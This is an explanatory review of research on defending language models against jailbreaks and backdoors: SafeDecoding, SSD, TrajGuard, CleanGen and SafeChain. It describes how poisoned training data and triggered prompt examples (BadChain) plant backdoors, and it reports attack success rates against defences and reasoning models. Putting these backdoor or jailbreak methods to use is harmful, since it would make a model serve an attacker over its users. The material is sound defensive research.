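SSD uses a different kind of expert, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained to stop after a harmful opening. The small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than writing each token separately with the large model. The software also tracks how many drafted tokens it accepts in each block of seven. The two models mostly agree on harmless requests, so the software treats low agreement as a sign of a possible attack.

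SafeDecoding considers only tokens that rank highly in both models, so it can miss a refusal to which the original model gives a very low probability. SSD does much the same while agreement is high, but when agreement drops, it accepts top tokens from either model and gives the expert more weight. It also keeps checking agreement throughout the reply. The table compares the two defences on Llama 2 7B. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal a car in a video game, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

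| Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 10-token opening | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| Attack success, 40-token opening | 34.6% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| XSTest refusals, model judge | 20.0% | 28.4% | 20.8% |
| XSTest refusals, phrase search | 26.8% | 65.6% | 30.4% |
| GSM8K score | 15.9% | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Time per token, relative | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

SafeDecoding also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless questions, an effect that MT-Bench and the other helpfulness test in the original paper were not designed to measure. The size of the increase depends heavily on the scoring method. The refusal rate more than doubled when measured by a phrase search, but rose by 8.4 percentage points when a language model judged the replies. Many replies probably opened with an apology and then answered the question, much as 31 replies to harmful requests refused and then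 complied.

SSD also has drawbacks. On the larger Llama 2 13B, it lowered the GSM8K score from 32.3% to 26.5%, presumably because the small expert is poor at mathematics, while SafeDecoding lowered it only to 31.5%. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding lowered the score more, from 24.6% to 15.5%, compared with 22.4% for SSD. But SafeDecoding protected Vicuna slightly better against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception. Wang and colleagues suspect that Vicuna and their small expert differ too much in conversational style.

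### Newer models and stronger attacks

Other groups have found a somewhat larger loss of quality than Xu and colleagues did. *SafeInt* (2025), which proposes a defence that alters a model's internal representations, reports that SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 5.21 to 4.84, or 7%, compared with 1% in the original paper. Vicuna's score without any defence also differed (5.21 in *SafeInt*, 6.70 in the original paper), so the two set-ups were not the same.

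SafeDecoding still helps on at least one newer model. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) found that it substantially reduced the risk of harmful output from Llama 3.1 8B under GCG attacks, though by less than their own method. They optimized the attacks against the undefended model, so the test does not measure how well SafeDecoding works against an attacker who knows about it.

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search for a successful prompt. *SafeInt* tested its own method this way by running GCG and AutoDAN against the defended Vicuna, and the attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time under GPT-4-style judging. SafeDecoding needs the same kind of test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) warns that fixed attacks make defences look effective. Its own combination of filters was partly effective against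 an adaptive attack, lowering the success rate by 29.3 percentage points compared with the undefended model. But refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on a Qwen model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. XSTest is designed to provoke such mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use would be far lower.

Greedy decoding is another reason to treat the original success rates as optimistic. It always gives the same reply to a given prompt, while many deployed systems sample their replies and users can ask again. In the worked example with softmax, "Sure" kept a 4% chance, so a user who tried 20 times would have about a 57% chance of getting that opening at least once. Xu and colleagues tested a common form of sampling on Vicuna and found that attacks succeeded slightly more often as the sampling allowed less likely tokens.

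Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, measured how much greedy tests can miss. Their program searches a model's possible replies for harmful ones that are not too improbable. One set of attack prompts succeeded against Qwen 3 in 13% of cases with greedy decoding, but the search found a harmful reply for 47%. For another set, used on Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 25% to 39%. They did not test SafeDecoding, but they examined a model with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its internal states are disturbed. The search found no harmful replies under the default settings and found them for 2.3% of prompts under riskier ones, so success rates can stay low even under this kind of search.

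### Checking the whole reply

Some recent defences no longer focus on the opening of a reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that under attack Vicuna's internal states drifted almost immediately towards those typical of harmful requests, while those of Llama 2 7B took more than 37 tokens to do so. A defence that stops after two tokens cannot respond to drift that occurs so late.

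After each token, TrajGuard measures whether the model's internal state is closer to its states for harmful or harmless instructions. It averages these measurements over recent tokens, and if the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses and asks the model to judge the text so far. Liu and colleagues report that it stopped 95% of attacks on average across 12 methods and four models, with false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests. They did not include SafeDecoding in their comparison, so these figures don't show which defense works better.

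Kang and colleagues' method also works on the whole reply. A separate safety model checks each completed statement, and the software rewrites any that the model rates too risky. Kang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the risk that holds with a chosen probability, which SafeDecoding does not offer. But the proof defines risk as the safety model's estimate, so the limit does not account for harmful text that the model fails to recognize. The proof also relies on a sample of earlier prompts being representative of later ones, and an attacker looking for unusual inputs has an incentive to make that assumption false.

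## Backdoor attacks, CleanGen and safety data for reasoning models

ArtPrompt and ChatBug change the input to a finished model. A backdoor attack starts earlier, with the data the model learns from.

### How altered examples plant a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning by taking a small share of the training examples, adding a trigger to each instruction and replacing the answer. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole topic. For example, if the altered examples pair the phrase "blue heron" with praise for one brand of shoe, the model learns to praise that brand whenever the phrase appears. The unaltered examples teach it to behave normally otherwise.

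Unlike a jailbreak, where the attacker types the prompt, a backdoor is planted before anyone uses the model. An innocent user may type the trigger by accident, and ordinary safety tests are likely to miss the behaviour it sets off because they don't contain the trigger.

Earlier research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of web text, assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That would make large models harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100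 documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made little difference.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the pretraining experiment tested only a backdoor that produces gibberish, and only on models much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

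More elaborate backdoors can last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the poisoned documents stated the link between a trigger and an action as if it were a fact, and the finished agent acted on it. These backdoors survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A filter on the training data would have to catch almost every poisoned document, so monitoring the agent's actions is more practical, according to the paper.

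### BadChain: a backdoor in the prompt

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor attack that works through the prompt and needs no access to the training data. Users often include worked examples in a prompt to show a model how to reason through a problem. The attack alters some of these examples by adding a trigger and an extra reasoning step that leads to a wrong answer. When a new question contained the trigger, the model usually added the same step. In the arithmetic tests, the step multiplied the correct answer by 2.1.

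Across six reasoning benchmarks, the attack's average success rate was 97.0% against GPT-4 and 76.6% against Llama 2, the most resistant of the four models. Two defences based on shuffling did little to stop it. Like the dishonest insider in the group's study of shopping chatbots, the attacker must be able to change the user's prompt, for instance by running a prompt-writing service.

Poovendran's group and collaborators at other universities published the paper at ICLR in 2024. Its six authors include Jiang and Poovendran but not Niu.

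### How CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an EMNLP conference paper on which Niu is the fourth of seven authors, presents a defence for people who download a model without knowing what data it was trained on. It builds on the observation that a trigger makes a backdoored model assign very high probabilities to the attacker's words, while a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data assigns them low ones. Like SafeDecoding, CleanGen compares two models' probabilities, but it does so throughout the reply.

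The suspect model first proposes the next k = 4 tokens. The reference model then scores all four in a single pass, and the software calculates a suspicion score for each:

s = P(token | text so far) / P_ref(token | text so far)

If a token's score reaches the threshold, α = 20, the software discards that token and any proposed after it. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there.

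For example, if the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and CleanGen replaces the token. If the reference model gives it 0.30, the score is 3 and the token stays. Because no probability can exceed 1, a score can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference probability is 0.05 or less, so CleanGen never replaces a token with a higher reference probability.

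In one of the paper's examples, a backdoored model responds that stealing corn from the roadside is acceptable. The opening "Yes" scores about 1,266, so CleanGen would replace it. The word "I" soon afterwards scores 16.7, which is below the threshold.

Proposing four tokens at a time is a compromise. Checking every token separately requires many passes through the reference model, but a long proposal wastes work if CleanGen rejects an early token. Suppose CleanGen replaces each token with probability q, independently of the others. A round then adds (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)/q tokens to the reply on average. It takes k passes through the suspect model and one through the reference model, so the time per token, relative to using no defence, is

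(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

This assumes that a pass through either model takes the same time. With the measured value q = 0.089, the formula gives 2.00 for k = 1, 1.43 for k = 4 and 2.21 for k = 20. The measured averages were somewhat lower, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93, but were also lowest at k = 4 and highest at k = 20.

### Results on five attacks

Li and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. One made the model negative about Joe Biden, another added an unwanted line to Python code, and AutoPoison inserted the name McDonald's into unrelated answers. The other two, both versions of Chat Backdoor, made the model help with robbery after a mention of banking, one within a single message and the other over two turns.

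The table compares CleanGen with fine-pruning, which removes some of a model's weights and then retrains it on clean data. The first three numeric columns show the attack success rate, and the last shows the time per token with CleanGen relative to no defence.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-pruning | CleanGen | MT-Bench, no defence | MT-Bench, CleanGen | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Biden | 35% | 12% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 | 1.50 |
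| Code injection | 45% | 9% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 | 1.30 |
| AutoPoison | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 | 1.21 |
| Chat Backdoor, two turns | 65% | 2% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 | 1.19 |
| Chat Backdoor, one turn | 77% | 11% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 | 1.32 |

Fine-pruning matched CleanGen on two attacks but lowered MT-Bench scores to between 3.76 and 4.70. CleanGen's main advantage is that it stops the attacks without making the model much less useful.

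However, the helpfulness scores partly reflect the quality of the reference model. In the Biden and code tests, the reference model was more capable than the model it protected, which explains why the scores rose. With a reference model built from Llama 2 13B, Vicuna's score rose from 6.31 to 6.56. Someone who already has a trustworthy model that good might use it instead. CleanGen makes more sense when the suspect model can do something the reference model cannot.

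Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. For each of three models, Li and colleagues reviewed the answers to 40 questions without triggers and found that CleanGen had partly changed the meaning of seven or eight. Most of these were answers to open-ended questions, such as writing tasks.

### The choice of reference model

CleanGen compares two models' probabilities token by token, so both must use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. This mostly limits the choice to related models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 2,000 public examples, 200 of which concerned harmlessness.

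The reference model does not have to be completely clean, but the same attacker must not have poisoned it. When the researchers used reference models with unrelated backdoors, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Even when the two models had different versions of Chat Backdoor, the highest success rate was 6%.

Poisoned web pages are a more serious problem because different developers may train on the same pages. If both models learn the same backdoor, both assign the attacker's words a high probability, so the ratio stays near 1 and CleanGen leaves the words in place. Users often cannot rule this out because developers rarely disclose their training data.

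The threshold matters more when the model samples its replies. With greedy decoding, every threshold from 5 to 50 kept attack success at or below 4%. With two common sampling methods, the one-turn Chat Backdoor succeeded 13% and 20% of the time at a threshold of 50, but at most 5% of the time at a threshold of 20. None of these attacks was designed to keep its scores under the threshold.

### Later tests of CleanGen

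Later studies have found that CleanGen works well against fixed, out-of-place content if the reference model suits the task. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it on three backdoors in Llama 2 that had succeeded 90% to nearly 100% of the time. With a cleanly fine-tuned reference model, CleanGen reduced all three success rates to zero and hardly affected accuracy on normal inputs.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained mixed results when they tested CleanGen in *Merge Hijacking*. Their attack hides a backdoor in a model that a user later combines with others. When the backdoor produced a fixed word, CleanGen again reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When the backdoor reversed the correct label in a classification task, the success rate fell only from about 96% to 71%. The 5% limit probably explains much of the difference. When classifying whether a tweet is hateful, a clean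 model may give the wrong label a probability of 30%, which is above the limit, so CleanGen cannot replace it.

Accuracy on clean inputs also fell, for example from 84.8% to 56.8% on hate-speech detection in the fixed-word test. Yuan and colleagues used a reference model fine-tuned to classify news articles, which probably gave many correct answers low probabilities and caused CleanGen to discard them.

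In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), CleanGen brought the tone of a backdoored Llama 2 closer to normal than CROW did, even though biased opinions might seem equally hard to detect because a clean model could also express them. CROW is a defence that makes a model's internal processing more consistent.

CleanGen's least favourable results come from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), in which a different group proposes a rival defence. The group tested four backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. Across five models, CleanGen at its default settings reduced the attacks' average success rate from 65% to 38%. It helped least on Qwen3 8B, where the rate fell from 65% to 50%. The group's own method, which weakens about 0.1% of a model's neurons, reduced the average to 3%.

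The reference model may be part of the reason here too. If it has had little safety training, it may also be fairly likely to comply with a harmful request, and CleanGen will then accept the suspect model's compliant tokens.

### How safe are reasoning models?

Niu and his co-authors have also studied how training data can make models safer. *SafeChain*, published in the Findings of ACL 2025, is about reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their final answer. The chain can contain harmful instructions even when the final answer is a refusal, and some developers show the chain to users.

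Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested 13 reasoning models on the 310 requests in StrongReject, which violate usage policies, and on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama Guard judged the replies. It had agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 272 replies, compared with 70% for a search for refusal phrases.

DeepSeek's R1 gave safe replies to 84.7% of the StrongReject requests and 62.8% of the jailbreak prompts. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output did worse on StrongReject, ranging from 19.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version to 55.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one (R1-70B). On the jailbreak prompts, R1-70B did slightly better than R1, at 67.2%.

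Jiang and colleagues conclude that no model was strongly safe on both sets, but their table contradicts this. On smaller samples of the two sets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave safe replies 100% of the time for StrongReject and 99.2% for WildJailbreak. External filters may have raised the scores of Claude and the other models accessed through a company's servers.

The weaker models looked less safe when given the same request repeatedly. When R1-70B answered each of 60 StrongReject requests five times, 60% of its replies were safe, but all five replies were safe for only 33% of the requests.

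The researchers also judged the DeepSeek models' chains of thought separately from their final answers. On StrongReject, 22.4% of replies had an unsafe chain followed by a safe answer. Only 1.7% had a safe chain followed by an unsafe answer, but the share was 6.5% on the jailbreak prompts.

### Changing how long a model thinks

Jiang and colleagues then controlled the chain of thought in three ways. ZeroThink inserts an empty thinking section at the start of the reply, so the model goes straight to its answer. LessThink inserts a short, fixed thought that the question needs little thinking. MoreThink replaces the marker that ends the thinking section with a word such as "Wait", so the model keeps thinking. MoreThink stops after ten replacements or 10,000 tokens of thinking. ZeroThink uses the same weakness as ChatBug, since both supply the beginning of the model's reply.

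The table shows the share of safe replies with greedy decoding.

| Model and prompts | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, StrongReject | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-1.5B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
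| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Skipping the chain of thought improved safety the most. Part of the gain is automatic, because the safety measure covers both the chain and the answer, and an empty chain cannot contain anything harmful. But unsafe chains followed by safe answers were too rare to explain the whole improvement, so the answers must also have become safer.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models tend to respond safely at first, but that long reasoning can override this tendency. They also suggest that MoreThink helps by letting the model reconsider. But ZeroThink gives up the reasoning that makes these models useful, and MoreThink is slow.

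### Training on safe chains of thought

The SafeChain dataset is meant to improve safety without either drawback. The researchers took 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and had R1-70B answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five replies safe, then picked one reply at random. This produced 40,000 examples with full chains of thought and cost about $200.

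They fine-tuned two models on these examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. These answers had no long chains of thought. MATH-500 tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and XSTest again measures refusals of harmless questions.

| Model and training data | StrongReject, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | XSTest refusals | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
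|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, no extra training | 36.4% | 49.6% | 3.2% | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 4.4% | 83.6% | 39.6% |
| R1-7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 8.4% | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| R1-8B, no extra training | 46.6% | 48.8% | 2.0% | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| R1-8B, SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 83.2% | 40.5% |
| R1-8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 5.2% | 70.0% | 17.4% |

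Training on SafeChain largely preserved the models' abilities but left them far from safe. R1-7B still gave unsafe replies to nearly half the StrongReject requests. Training on GPT-3.5's answers made both models much safer and raised their scores on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, but more than halved their scores on a third, LiveCodeBench. Llama Guard both filtered the SafeChain data and scored the results, which could have favoured SafeChain, yet the models trained on GPT-3.5's answers still scored far higher on safety.

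A later study, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), found that training on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 did not significantly improve safety, and identified five risky patterns that contributed to this. Short or template-based reasoning improved safety about as much as long reasoning did. This fits the results for ZeroThink and the GPT-3.5 answers, which also improved safety without a long chain of thought.

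### Work on training data in general

Two other projects are more about instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions, than about safety. Magpie, by Xu, Niu and colleagues, draws training data from aligned models. Given only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, an aligned model writes a plausible request, which it can then answer. The group also found that larger models are not always better teachers, a result it calls the Larger Models' Paradox. According to the abstract on *Luyao Niu*, the researchers tested 20 models as teachers for five base models and found that the best teacher for a base model depends partly on how compatible the two are. Related work listed there found that small models, with around 3 billion parameters, learned better from short, simple chains of reasoning than from long ones.
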